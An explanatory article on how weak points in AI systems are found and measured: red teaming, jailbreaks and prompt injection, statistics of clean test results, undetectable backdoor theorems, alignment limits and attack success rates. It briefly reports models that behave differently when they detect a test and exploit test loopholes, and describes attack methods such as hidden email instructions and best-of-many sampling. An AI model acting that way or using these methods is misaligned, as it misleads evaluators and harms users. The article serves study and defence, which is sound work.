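# Finding the Weak Points of AI Systems: Methods, Evidence, Dual Use and Disclosure

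## What a weak point is and what a test can show

An artificial intelligence (AI) system is software that performs tasks such as answering questions, sorting images or writing programs. Most current systems learn to do this by training on large amounts of data. The best-known kind, the large language model, takes in text (and often images) and produces text in reply. A model connected to tools such as a web browser or an email account can also act, and people then call it an agent. Because programmers didn't write out the rules for how these systems behave, nobody can tell in advance where they will go wrong, so developers, academics, government institutes and criminals all have to search for the failures.

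People were looking for weak points in AI systems well before chatbots. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) dates early attacks on the simple classifiers inside spam filters to 2004. In 2013 two research groups independently found an efficient way to fool neural networks. In image recognition, this can be done with a change to a picture that is too small for a person to see. Language models fail more unevenly. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) calls their abilities "jagged" because at the start of that year leading systems answered expert-level science questions but still had trouble counting the objects in a picture.

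### Limits, failure modes, vulnerabilities and flaws

A capability limit is a task that a system cannot do under stated conditions, even with the best prompts and tools those conditions allow. For example, a chatbot with no internet connection cannot report whether the 8:15 train is late this morning, however the question is worded. Giving it access to the live timetable would let it answer, but would also change the conditions.

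A failure mode is a recurring way a system goes wrong on tasks it can otherwise do. For example, an assistant that converts recipes from cups to grams might get nearly all of them right but occasionally drop an ingredient when the recipe is long.

A failure mode is a vulnerability when an adversary can trigger it to cause harm. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues at Microsoft, 2025) gives the example of an assistant that summarises a person's email. A scammer sends a message with a hidden instruction, the assistant follows it, and a malicious link appears in the summary.

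"Flaw" is the broadest term. People who write disclosure rules for AI use it for vulnerabilities and also for unsafe or unreliable behaviour that needs no attacker. For example, a health chatbot has a flaw if it tells a parent to give a small child the adult dose of a medicine, even if nobody tried to trick it.

The same behaviour can move between these categories as people learn about it. An assistant that skips clauses in long contracts has a failure mode, which becomes a vulnerability when a supplier notices and can hide an unpleasant clause where the assistant will miss it. A limit can also protect a model from attack. Bullwinkel and colleagues point out that a large model may be able to decode a message in an unusual encoding, and so may follow a malicious instruction written that way. A small model that can't decode the message can't follow the instruction.

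### Who is attacking, and with what

Saying that a model "resists attack" means very little until someone specifies the attack. A threat model does this by describing what the attacker wants and knows, what they may do, and what resources they have. The threat model matters because a system can be safe enough against a teenager with a free account and one evening, but hopeless against an intelligence agency with a stolen copy of the model and a year to study it.

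NIST breaks down attacks on predictive systems, such as classifiers, along similar lines. The attacker may want to make the system unavailable, make its output wrong in a way that serves the attacker, or extract private information. The attacker's means range from sending ordinary queries to tampering with the training data or source code. A white-box attacker has full knowledge of the system, including its training data and architecture. A black-box attacker has little or no knowledge of it and can often only send inputs and observe the outputs. A grey-box attacker has partial knowledge, such as the model's architecture but not its parameters (the numbers that training sets, also called weights). NIST regards black-box attacks as the most practical and defends white-box testing as a check against the worst case. Attackers normally have close to white-box knowledge of an open-weight model,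 because its maker has published the parameters and anyone can download them.

Jailbreaks and prompt injections are two common attacks on language models. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to produce what its safeguards are meant to block. A prompt injection hides instructions in material the model reads, such as a web page or the scammer's email above, and the model follows them against its user's wishes. The two are easiest to tell apart by the user's role, which is usually attacker in a jailbreak and victim in a prompt injection.

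### Red teaming

Red teaming means trying to make a system fail or misbehave in order to learn how it does so. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces the name to Kriegsspiel, a tabletop war game that the Prussian army adopted in 1812, with blue pieces for Prussia and red for the enemy. In the RAND Corporation's Cold War simulations for the US government, red stood for the Soviet Union. The National Security Agency brought the idea to computing in the 1980s, when it had independent evaluators play the attacker against classified systems. In computer security, the term now fairly consistently means trying to get into a particular network or building the way a real intruder would.

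The meaning of "red teaming" is not settled in AI. At the hacker conference DEF CON in August 2023, thousands of people signed up to test eight language models in a contest that the White House co-hosted. They tried, for example, to make the models insist on a wrong answer to a maths problem or output a fake credit card number. The organisers called this red teaming. CSET, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, objected that typing clever prompts is closer to stress-testing software than to what security red teams do. Such prompting leaves out theft of the model and poisoning of its training data, as well as every AI system that doesn't take text. Just over a year later, CSET held a workshop on AI testing, where participants generally agreed that red teaming involves adversarial methods. CSET (2025) adds in a footnote that some practitioners think it need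 not, because the term now covers safety testing in which nobody plays an adversary. People also use it interchangeably with "capability elicitation", which means getting a model to show the most it can do.

*From Firewalls to Frontiers* (Sinha, Grimes and colleagues, 2025) argues that "red teaming" should return to its meaning in computer security. On this view, its defining feature is emulating an adversary, and real adversaries attack the weakest link, whether it is the model or the ordinary software around it. The paper cites a review of 99 papers on AI red teams and 69 on computer-security red teams. None of the security papers described a team exploiting an AI component, and none of the AI papers described scanning a system or exploiting its conventional software. Opponents of merging the two fields reply that AI differs in kind from other software and that the security framework would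 impose the wrong structure on a young field.

Majumdar and colleagues also think the practice has narrowed, but they point to a different loss. They say red teaming was a way of questioning a whole plan, and that it should begin before anyone has built anything, by asking whether the problem needs AI. Chouldechova and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, complain instead that the term has grown so broad that it blurs into benchmarking, which means running a fixed set of test questions and counting the results. Practitioners disagree too. In the interviews for *Organization Matters* (2025), staff at outsourcing firms described red teaming as simulating attacks to find technical risks, while a risk manager described something closer to content moderation done in advance.

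What companies mean by "we red-teamed it" matters because they offer the statement as evidence. It can refer to a week of simulated intrusion, an afternoon of volunteers typing prompts or an automated run of stock questions, and these are evidence of different things.

### Presence and absence

Any of these tests can prove that a failure exists by finding one, but a run without failures, however long, does not prove that there are none.

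The computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra said of ordinary software, in the lecture *On the reliability of programs*, that testing works very well "to show the presence of bugs but never to show their absence". His example was the multiplication circuit in his university's computer. The machine handled numbers 27 binary digits long, so there were 2<sup>54</sup> possible multiplications, and it could do 2<sup>14</sup> of them a second. Trying each one once would take 2<sup>40</sup> seconds, or roughly 30,000 years. Any feasible test covers a negligible fraction of the cases and can miss whole classes of them.

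Language models are harder to test. A vocabulary of 50,000 words allows about 10<sup>47</sup> different strings of ten words, and people send prompts thousands of words long. Many systems also choose their words partly at random, so a prompt that produced a good answer once may still produce a bad one later.

Dijkstra's solution was to stop treating the program as a black box and study its structure, so that one can reason that if certain cases work, the others must too. This is hardest to do with a neural network, because a trained model is a mass of numbers rather than source code written for people to read. Sinha and colleagues list this opacity among the differences between AI and other software.

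The essay *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* notes that the rule in its title has exceptions. If a program has only finitely many possible inputs, testing all of them does show that the bugs are absent. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) shows that a clean result that falls short of proof can still be strong evidence when the harm in question would be common in an unsafe model, but that it becomes very weak evidence when the harm would be rare.

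An observed failure is evidence of a weak point only if the judge, the person or program that decides whether an attack succeeded, classified it correctly. A judge can mistake a harmless answer for a dangerous one, so a failure that a second tester can reproduce is much stronger evidence than a screenshot.

The asymmetry is reversed for capability limits. One success refutes the claim that a system *cannot* do something, but a hundred failed attempts may only mean that the testers prompted the system poorly.

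Dijkstra's multiplier could not distinguish a test from real work, but Bengio and colleagues report that it has become more common for models to do so, and to exploit loopholes in the tests. A model may behave well when its input looks like a test but differently in use. In that case, a test that finds no failures is poor evidence of how the model will behave in use, even on very similar inputs.

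### Three questions that get mixed up

Suppose a tester finds a prompt that makes a bank's chatbot reveal another customer's balance. One reproducible example is enough to show that the failure exists, but not how often it happens in ordinary use. To estimate that, someone would have to examine a sample of real conversations, or of test conversations that closely resemble them. How hard the failure is for an adversary to produce depends on the time, skill, access and money required, and can't be assessed until someone states a threat model.

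A failure can be very rare in ordinary use and still be easy for an attacker to cause. For example, a strange string of characters that no customer would type by accident might work every time for anyone who knows it. Other failures, such as miscounting the objects in a photograph, may happen every day and be of no use to criminals. Even a rare failure can happen often in a large service. If it occurs in one conversation in a million, a service that handles ten million conversations a day will see it about ten times a day.

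Bullwinkel and colleagues insist for this reason that red teaming is not safety benchmarking. Finding a failure does not show how likely it is, and it matters whether a hostile user had to work to produce it or an innocent user ran into it. Kaur similarly argues that a harm rate depends on the procedure for drawing out the harm, the scoring rule, the threat model and the sampling method as well as the model, so the rate can change while the model stays the same. This is also true of the attack success rate, the share of attack goals that a judge counts as met in a test. It helps show how hard a failure is to produce for attackers like those in the test, but it is a poor guide to what ordinary users will encounter.

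### Theatre or discovery

President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which his successor revoked in 2025, mentioned red teaming eight times and defined it as "a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system". In *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024) asked whether the term described a real practice. They surveyed 104 research papers and examined six exercises that companies and others had made public, on systems including Microsoft's Bing Chat, OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude.

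Feffer and colleagues examined six red-teaming exercises and found no agreed definition of red teaming. Crowdworkers and contest entrants got roughly 30 to 50 minutes per task and drifted towards whatever harm was easiest to produce, so the difficult risks could go untested, but two of the exercises lasted six or seven months. All six found problems, but only three led to specific examples of bad behaviour being published, and none led to a decision not to release the model. The repairs were hard to trace. In one rare case where a company visibly responded, researchers had found a way to make ChatGPT reveal its training data. They told OpenAI and published 90 days later, and the company acted only after publication. Feffer and colleagues concluded that offering red teaming as the answer to every worry about safety "verges on security theater", meaning a show of protection that mostly reassures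 the audience.

The same six cases supply the best argument for red teaming, because in each of them it brought out harmful behaviour that more systematic methods seemed to have missed. A person who gets an odd answer can follow it up, whereas a benchmark contains only questions written beforehand. So the charge of theatre seems right about how companies and regulators use red teaming, but wrong if it means that the testing itself has no value. CSET describes the results as a snapshot of possible outcomes under specific conditions, and they can't support much stronger claims than that.

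*Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (2025), a proposal for public red teaming, identifies the practice's main aim as coverage, a comprehensive view of everything harmful that a system might do. Later work gives reason to doubt that red teams get near it. In *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) took the instructions from five real exercises and rewrote each for three kinds of harm at three levels of detail, which made 45 versions. They had the same attacking program produce 100 attacks from each version and ran every attack against five open-weight models, for 22,500 attacks. Very general and very specific descriptions of the harm both led to more successful attacks than moderately detailed ones. Attacks also succeeded more often when the instructions included examples, and less often when they defined the harm. The researchers write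 that what an exercise covers is "a design decision rather than a discovery". The attacker here was a program, and people may respond less strongly to a change of wording. Still, a report that testers found nothing is hard to interpret without the instructions they were given.

### Knowledge that serves both sides

Bullwinkel and colleagues tested a model that accepted both text and images, and found its safeguards much easier to get around through image input than through text. A developer can use this finding to decide what to work on next, which is the purpose of red teaming, but an attacker can also use it to decide which input to try. Knowledge that helps both those who cause a harm and those who prevent it is usually called dual-use knowledge.

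How much each side gains depends largely on how quickly the weakness can be fixed. Ordinary software bugs often need only a small change to the code. Many of the best-known weaknesses in AI systems have no known fix. Sinha and colleagues note that researchers have spent over a decade studying images doctored to make classifiers mislabel them, and have made little progress. With an open-weight model, even a good fix does not reach the copies that people have already downloaded. Testers therefore have a reason to keep quiet, or to tell the developer first and the public later, a practice known as coordinated disclosure. But if they keep quiet, a hospital or bank choosing a model cannot tell which harms they looked for, or whether any of those harms are relevant to its planned use.

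## What clean test results can prove

Suppose a developer runs 10,000 test conversations and finds no failures. This result puts an upper limit on how often the system can be failing, but it doesn't prove that the system never fails.

### The rule of three

Let p be the share of uses in which the system fails. If each test is an independent draw from those uses, one test comes out clean with probability 1 − p, and n tests in a row come out clean with probability (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>. When p is large, a long clean run would be a remarkable coincidence. Statisticians conventionally rule out any value of p that would give the coincidence less than a 5% chance, so the highest value left standing solves

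(1 − p)<sup>n</sup> = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) ≈ −p, so np ≈ 3 and p ≈ 3/n. After n clean tests, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is therefore about 3/n, a result known as the rule of three.

For 10,000 clean tests, the upper bound on the failure rate is 0.03%. For a service with 100 million uses a day, that result is compatible with anything from zero to 30,000 failures a day. To lower the bound to one failure a day, the developer would need about 300 million clean tests, three times the number of daily uses.

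The 95% means that if the failure rate were above the bound, fewer than one in twenty test runs of this size would produce no failures. It doesn't mean that this system has a 95% chance of being below the bound, because that chance also depends on how likely failures seemed before the test.

The rule is a standard tool in drug safety. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, it appeared in the medical literature by 1975, and regulators require it when a trial finds no cases of a particular side effect. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* warns readers of such trials to ask how thoroughly anyone looked for side effects. The same caution applies to AI tests, because if the judge detects only half of all failures, the bound doubles to 6/n.

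Kaur applies this kind of arithmetic to AdvBench, a public set of 520 prompts for testing whether models produce harmful output. If a model produces no harmful output on any of the 520, the upper bound on its harm rate is about 0.57%. This result is about 14 times as likely from a model with a harm rate of 0.5% as from one with a rate of 1%, but only about 1.3 times as likely from a model with a rate of 0.05% as from one with a rate of 0.1%.

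Bigger tests lower the ceiling but never remove it. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) evaluated models on a million variants of school maths problems. Where a model made no mistakes at all, the paper still gave a range of zero to 5.3 failures per million. (The rule of three would give 3 per million. The higher figure reflects a stricter standard than 95%.)

### Independent draws from real use

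Ten thousand rewordings of the same 50 questions are not 10,000 independent tests, because a model that handles one wording of a question will probably handle most of the others. An agent's tasks may not be independent either. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025) points out that the independence assumption fails when tasks depend on each other through memory or tools. For example, an agent that misreads a file in the morning may get every task wrong for the rest of the day.

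The tests also have to resemble real use, and a benchmark of hand-picked prompts usually doesn't. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) describes a more realistic test, in which a new model continues conversations that began with a different model. For six of nine categories of disallowed content, this method predicted the real rate of misbehaviour better than a set of deliberately difficult prompts did. But where the real rate had changed by less than a factor of 1.5 between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, assuming that the old rate would continue gave a better forecast than this method in six of nine cases.

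Even a perfect sample of real use would not help much against an adversary. If one prompt in ten billion makes a model fail, a test of 10,000 random prompts will almost certainly come out clean, and the upper bound of 0.03% on the failure rate will be correct. But an attacker who finds one of the failing prompts can send it repeatedly, and close to 100% of their messages may then cause the failure. The bound applies only to the mix of inputs tested, and the attacker sends a different mix. More random testing doesn't solve this, because any bound above zero leaves room for the single failing input an attacker needs.

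*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) shows how much the mix of prompts matters even without an attacker. The researchers generated random prompts from several artificial distributions and estimated how often models gave extremely long or repetitive replies. They used a staged search to measure very rare events with few evaluations. At each stage, a program keeps the prompts with the most extreme replies and searches near them for worse ones. Multiplying the shares kept at each stage gives the overall probability, so if each stage keeps the worst tenth, six stages reach a one-in-a-million event. The method needed as few as 200 evaluations, but the estimates varied substantially with the prompt distribution as well as the model. The researchers warn against reading them as estimates of what happens in real use.

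### Forecasting from near misses

Counting failures leaves out how likely the model was to fail on each prompt. Two prompts may both get a refusal in a test even though the model would comply with one of them once in a hundred tries and with the other once in a billion. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) uses these probabilities to predict failures in much larger volumes of use.

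The first step is to estimate the elicitation probability of each prompt in a small test, which is the probability that the model responds to it with the unwanted behaviour. Researchers can estimate this by sampling many answers to the same prompt. If the behaviour is producing a specific sentence, they can instead calculate it directly from the probabilities the model assigns to each word.

Next they rank the prompts by elicitation probability. In a test of 1,000 prompts, the highest probability is roughly the level that one prompt in 1,000 reaches, the second highest the level that two in 1,000 reach, and so on. The developer wants to know the level that one prompt in 100,000 would reach, but no prompt in the test is that extreme.

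To get there, the researchers convert each elicitation probability p into a score, ψ = −log(−log p), which spreads out the very small probabilities. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with record highs, gives some reason to expect a straight line at the top end:

log(share of prompts scoring above ψ) ≈ aψ + b

Fitting a and b to the ten highest scores gives a line that can be extended to rarer prompts. The forecast can therefore indicate a risk of a successful jailbreak even when every attempt in the test has failed.

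The main experiments covered instructions for 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, with up to 100,000 machine-written prompts for each. The researchers used samples of 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual value 72% of the time. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, so the forecasts that missed by more than a factor of ten must have been off by a factor of thousands on average. A simpler method, which fits a bell curve to all the scores, had an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude. Its forecasts were too low 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the straight-line method. Low forecasts are the more dangerous error because they make a model look safer than it is.

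Most of these forecasts estimated the probability that a model would produce one exact sentence, which is not quite the same as a successful jailbreak. In a smaller experiment on Claude 3.5 Haiku, Jones and colleagues sampled whole answers and checked them for a telltale keyword. In some cases, no prompt in the small test worked more than half the time, but one in the larger set did. The forecasts predicted this in 75% of those cases.

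Small risks add up over many prompts. If 100,000 prompts each have a one-in-100,000 chance of producing a harmful answer, the chance of getting at least one harmful answer is about 63%, although no single prompt looks worrying.

The method has only been checked on sets of prompts at most 1,000 times the size of the tests, whereas a popular model handles billions of requests. Jones and colleagues also assumed that test prompts and real prompts come from the same distribution, and that users don't adapt their prompts to the model.

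Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, took real user prompts that a public collection marked as toxic and measured the probability that a model's reply began with an offensive word. The forecast of the worst case was too low for all eleven models they tried.

Part of the error in such forecasts is due to chance, because the line is based on only a handful of prompts, and this usually makes the forecast too high. The top end of the line may also curve, which can make the forecast too high or too low. The most serious error occurs when the test happens to miss a rare kind of prompt. In a game where a model had to keep a password secret, Schwarzer and Niekum made 0.32% of the prompts optimised attacks. A test of 44 prompts usually contained none of these attacks, while a set of 891 usually contained at least one. When the test contained none, the line described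 only the ordinary prompts and badly underestimated the worst one.

If common prompts carry little information about rare ones, no better way of drawing the line can fix this. Schwarzer and Niekum instead trained models to have more predictable extremes. This cut the squared forecast error by factors of 14 to 60 in their two main experiments, but those used artificial tasks, and the largest language model they trained had 8 billion parameters. The approach also needs samples of the rare prompts during training, so it doesn't help with attacks nobody has thought of yet.

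### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

The failures discussed so far were accidents of training. A malicious developer can also hide one on purpose, and Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that testers may then have no practical way to find it.

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* gives the example of a bank that pays an outside company to train a program for approving loans. The company plants a backdoor, a hidden mechanism that lets anyone with a secret key turn a rejection into an approval by changing a few insignificant digits of the application. The company can sell these changes to applicants. The bank tests the program on past applications and finds it accurate, because the chance that any of them triggers the backdoor by accident is negligible.

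One version of the backdoor uses a digital signature, which anyone can check but only the holder of a secret key can produce. The altered program checks whether the application's details contain a valid signature. If they do, it gives the answer the attacker wants, and otherwise it behaves exactly like the original program. To find even one input on which the two programs differ, a tester would have to forge a signature, and cryptographers believe no method can do that in a practical amount of time. This works for any classifier, but the guarantee only covers testers who are limited to sending inputs and seeing outputs, because someone reading the code might spot the signature check.

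Goldwasser and colleagues therefore built a second version that stays hidden even under full inspection of the parameters and training data. It applies to narrower methods, including random Fourier features, which picks random features of the data and then learns how to weigh them. The attacker trains on the right data with the right algorithm but replaces the random numbers with numbers that contain a secret pattern. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient test can distinguish these from truly random numbers. The researchers gave a similar construction for neural networks with one hidden layer.

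The result also limits what anyone can certify about a finished model. Suppose a training method produces only classifiers that no small change to the input can fool. An attacker who can undetectably backdoor that method can produce a classifier that looks the same to every efficient test, yet can be fooled on every input by a small change. A certificate based only on examining the classifier therefore can't be trusted unless the training process is also trusted.

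The theorem doesn't show that the models people use today contain such backdoors. It assumes a dishonest trainer, and the version that holds even when the defender can inspect the model covers much simpler models than a modern chatbot. An undetectable backdoor may also be removable. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest having the customer supply the random numbers and verify the training, but this is expensive and does not suit a customer who is also paying for expertise. They show that the signature backdoor can survive a little further training, so such training isn't a dependable cure. Adding random noise to each input can disable a backdoor, but only if the defender knows roughly how large a change triggers it.

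The later paper *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) looks for conditions under which defence is possible. It describes a game in which the attacker alters a function on one input, the trigger, and the attack must work for a randomly chosen trigger. The paper proves that if an efficient algorithm can learn a class of functions from examples, an efficient defence exists for that class. It also shows, again under cryptographic assumptions, that no efficient defence exists for the class of all reasonably sized circuits, which includes most practical computation.

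*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (2024) explores removing a backdoor without looking for it, using an old method for repairing faulty programs. Suppose a calculator gives wrong answers for 15% of sums, scattered at random. To add x and y, one can pick a random number u, have the calculator work out x + u and y − u, and add the results. Repeating this with fresh random numbers and taking the most common answer makes an error very unlikely, even if the calculator always gets x + y wrong when given that sum directly. Most tasks people give to AI have no such structure. For example, nobody knows how to break a photograph of a cat into random pictures whose labels can be combined to give the label "cat".

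*Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024) extended the attack to some language models. The extended attack relies on a cryptographic technique for scrambling programs that is still far too slow for practical use. In this setup, even the models without a backdoor have to contain scrambled programs, which ordinary models don't.

*Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) shows how the trainer of a network with many layers can plant a backdoor without any scrambling. The backdoor is a secret pattern that the attacker can add to any input while leaving the network's output almost unchanged, so a very different input can pass for a familiar one. Even a tester with unlimited computing power and all the parameters can do only slightly better than guessing whether the trainer planted it. The theorem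 requires the network to begin with a fixed layer of random numbers that compresses the input, and the other layers must neither magnify nor shrink differences too much. Developers don't normally build chatbots this way.

Bogdanov and colleagues also report a weakness that Miranda Christ and Sam Gunn pointed out to them in the 2022 work. The random Fourier features backdoor is undetectable, but an outsider without the key can efficiently find inputs that fool the classifier at least as well as the attacker's, so the backdoor gives the attacker no advantage over outsiders.

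### Behaviour that training only makes rare

A language model learns from huge amounts of text, some of it abusive or dangerous. Developers then train it further to behave well, a process known as alignment. *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wolf, Avnery and colleagues, 2023) proves that, under certain assumptions, if alignment makes a bad behaviour rare but does not eliminate it, some prompt will bring it back.

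One analysis treats the model as a mixture of two sources of text, with a small share α coming from a badly behaved source and the rest from a well-behaved one. As the model continues a text, it gives more weight to whichever source was more likely to have produced the text so far. A prompt full of sentences typical of the bad source therefore shifts the model towards it.

Suppose α is one in 500 million, and each sentence in the prompt is 22,000 times as likely to come from the bad source as from the good one. After one sentence the odds of the bad source are about 1 to 23,000. After two they are roughly even, and after three they are about 20,000 to 1 in its favour. The general formula for a sufficient prompt length, in sentences, is

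(1/β) × (ln(1/α) + ln(1/ε) + ln 4)

Here β measures how much each sentence favours the bad source on average (about 10 in the example, since e<sup>10</sup> is about 22,000), and ε is how close the model's average behaviour must come to the bad source's level. Because α appears inside a logarithm, making the behaviour a thousand times rarer lengthens the attacker's prompt by less than one sentence in this example. Generating 1,000 answers and showing the user only the best-behaved one adds the same amount. Putting an instruction to behave well before the user's text helps more, because the attack prompt guaranteed by the theorem gets longer in proportion to the instruction's length.

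Any model can be written as a mixture of a good and a bad source, but the theorem also makes two strong assumptions, that the bad source keeps behaving badly whatever the prompt and that it stays clearly distinguishable from the good source as the text gets longer. Nobody has shown that real models meet these conditions. The theorem also doesn't apply if training removes the behaviour completely (α = 0), though a developer would have trouble proving this with tests, because clean results can't distinguish an α of zero from a very small one.

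Wolf and colleagues tested the idea on Llama 2 13B chat, an open-weight model from Meta. They couldn't extract the bad source from the model, so they trained a copy to show an unwanted trait (the opposite of agreeableness, in the main example) and prompted the original with sentences from the copy. The original model changed its behaviour after about three sentences, close to what their fitted curve predicted. A standard instruction to behave well delayed the change by about one sentence. They estimated that β was five times as large in the aligned model as in the same model before alignment, and therefore conjectured that alignment may make bad behaviour rarer but easier to trigger.

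The experiment supports the mechanism more than it supports the broad conclusion. Making a chatbot sound disagreeable is very different from making it give correct instructions for a weapon, and no prompt can draw out knowledge that a model doesn't have. The theorem covers only the next sentence, so it doesn't guarantee a long and useful harmful answer. It also assumes that the model's parameters are fixed and that an attacker can influence the model only through text. It doesn't cover a separate filter that blocks suspicious prompts or harmful answers. Nor does it cover changing the model's internal activity while it runs, an approach Wolf and colleagues recommend exploring.

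*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) derives a limit on how much any alignment method could improve a given model, as measured by a fixed score for good behaviour. The limit assumes an ideal score that captures exactly what people want. Even a method that reached this limit could leave some bad behaviour, and Wolf and colleagues' theorem would still apply to that behaviour if their assumptions held.

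## Measuring how often attacks succeed

When testers find failures, they usually report an attack success rate. Suppose a new jailbreak gets a rate of 65% on a chatbot, while an older one gets 40% on the same chatbot. The new jailbreak did better in that test, but Chouldechova and colleagues argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that published success rates often can't support the claim that one jailbreak is better than another in general.

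They use a drug trial as an analogy. If 65% of patients on a new drug survive for three years, against 40% on the standard treatment, doctors care because the figures estimate what would happen to other patients. The comparison would be worthless if the researchers had counted survivors after two years for the new drug and after three years for the old one. Competent medical researchers wouldn't make this mistake, but its equivalent is common in papers on jailbreaks.

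### What the rate estimates

An attack success rate estimates the probability that an attacker working under given conditions achieves a goal drawn at random. That probability is well defined only once the tester has specified a threat model and decided how to combine repeated tries at the same goal. The threat model's success criterion determines which answers count as successes. Its distribution of goals covers all the harmful requests the tester cares about and how common each kind is, and its conditions cover what the attacker knows, what they may do and what resources they have.

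In practice, a test uses a list of perhaps 100 requests in place of the full population of goals, and a judge in place of the true success criterion. For example, if success means an answer that breaks the company's usage policy, the true criterion is what an expert on that policy would decide after careful reading, but the judge may be a program that only checks whether the answer contains the words "I'm sorry".

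Chouldechova and colleagues say that two success rates can be meaningfully compared if they meet two requirements. Conceptual coherence means that the true values behind the rates are worth comparing. Two-year and three-year survival rates, for example, don't meet this requirement. Measurement validity means that the test measures those true values. A precise definition doesn't guarantee validity. In their example, a tester counts an attack as successful whenever the answer contains the word "hibiscus". Anyone could apply this rule without error, but the resulting rate wouldn't measure safety.

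The name "attack success rate" is misleading, because the rate is usually the percentage of goals that a tester achieves at least once. If a tester makes 50 attempts at each of 100 goals and exactly one attempt per goal works, the rate is 100%, although 98% of the attempts failed.

### One try or 392

In 2023 Yangsibo Huang and colleagues reported that their jailbreak succeeded at a rate of 0.89 on Llama 2 13B chat, against 0.31 for an established method. They generated one answer per request with the established method but 392 with their own, then had a scoring program pick the most promising of the 392 for the judge. Chouldechova and colleagues found that selecting an answer this way works almost as well as letting the judge search all of them. The 0.89 is therefore roughly the share of requests for which at least one of 392 answers was harmful, while the 0.31 is the share for which the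 only answer generated was harmful.

The arithmetic is the same as for a run of clean tests. If each of K independent tries succeeds with probability p, the probability of at least one success is

1 − (1 − p)<sup>K</sup>

If tries are independent, an attack that works 1% of the time has about a 60% chance of succeeding at least once in 90 tries and a 98% chance in 392 tries, even though the attack itself is no better. A fairer test would have given the established method 392 tries as well. This was possible because that method produces a series of 500 candidate prompts for each request, and Huang's team used only the last.

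Both kinds of rate can be useful. An attacker with an automated script, plenty of accounts and a way to recognise a good answer is close to the best-of-392 case. Someone whom the company bans after a few refusals is closer to the one-try case. But comparing one kind of rate with the other doesn't describe either attacker's situation.

The formula also doesn't work on an average success rate, because some requests succeed more often than others. Two models could both give a harmful answer 10% of the time, but the first does so 10% of the time on every request, while the second always complies with a tenth of the requests and never with the rest. After 50 tries per request, the first model will have given at least one harmful answer to 99.5% of the requests, and the second to only 10%.

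Chouldechova and colleagues repeated Huang's experiment, varying the settings that control how the model picks its words, including the temperature, which makes the choice more random as it rises. They generated 49 answers to each of 100 requests under every setting. On Llama 2 13B chat, the one-try rate stayed near 0.2 except at the highest temperatures. The best-of-49 rate rose with temperature throughout, because more requests moved from practically no chance of success to a small one, and 49 tries turn a small chance into a large one. Most of the effect that Huang's team had attributed to some settings making the model more vulnerable came from counting the best of many tries.

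A tester who can't afford thousands of tries per request can model these differences instead. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, assume that the chances of success across requests follow a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. When the number of tries per request goes from n to a larger number N, this gives approximately

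share still unbroken after N tries = share unbroken after n tries × (n/N)<sup>α</sup>

The exponent α, estimated from the small test, is low when many requests have a near-zero chance of success on each try. Suppose 40% of requests are unbroken after 100 tries and α is 0.4. The formula predicts that about 16% will be unbroken after 1,000. If every request had the same chance of success, almost none would remain unbroken. With 100 tries per request, the method predicted success rates at 1,000 tries with an average error of 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for a simpler method. In the same study, one attack on GPT-4.1-mini did worse than another at one try but overtook it by 15 tries, so the ranking of attacks can depend on the number of tries.

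Most attacks also come in several versions. In *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough*, Maple, Kumar and Tapwal (2026) ran nine versions of one attack against a small open-weight model, using 100 requests. The best version succeeded on 69% of the requests, and the average across versions was 39.7%. For 88% of the requests, at least one version succeeded. A paper could honestly report any of these figures as the attack's success rate. According to Chouldechova and colleagues, researchers already use "Top-1" for both the rate of the best single version and the share of goals on which at least one version works.

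The choice of baseline therefore matters. A large study by Junjie Chu and colleagues compared 17 jailbreak methods at about 50 tries per request, but gave the unmodified requests only one try. Chouldechova and colleagues sent each of the study's 160 published requests, unchanged, 50 times to Llama 2 7B chat, one of the safest models in the study, at a very high temperature. The model gave at least one answer judged harmful for 83% of the requests. In the original study, the best jailbreak had scored 88% on that model, and most had scored below 60%. The two teams used different judges, so the figures aren't strictly comparable. Still, if a new jailbreak doesn't clearly beat sending the unmodified request 50 times, there is little evidence that it adds much.

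### Requests that break no policy

Chu's team wrote the 160 requests to violate the usage policies of large AI companies, with ten for each of 16 kinds of violation. Without any jailbreak, the models complied with 31% to 52% of the requests, and with 80% to 94% in some categories. Rates this high mean that either the models were very unsafe or the requests were flawed.

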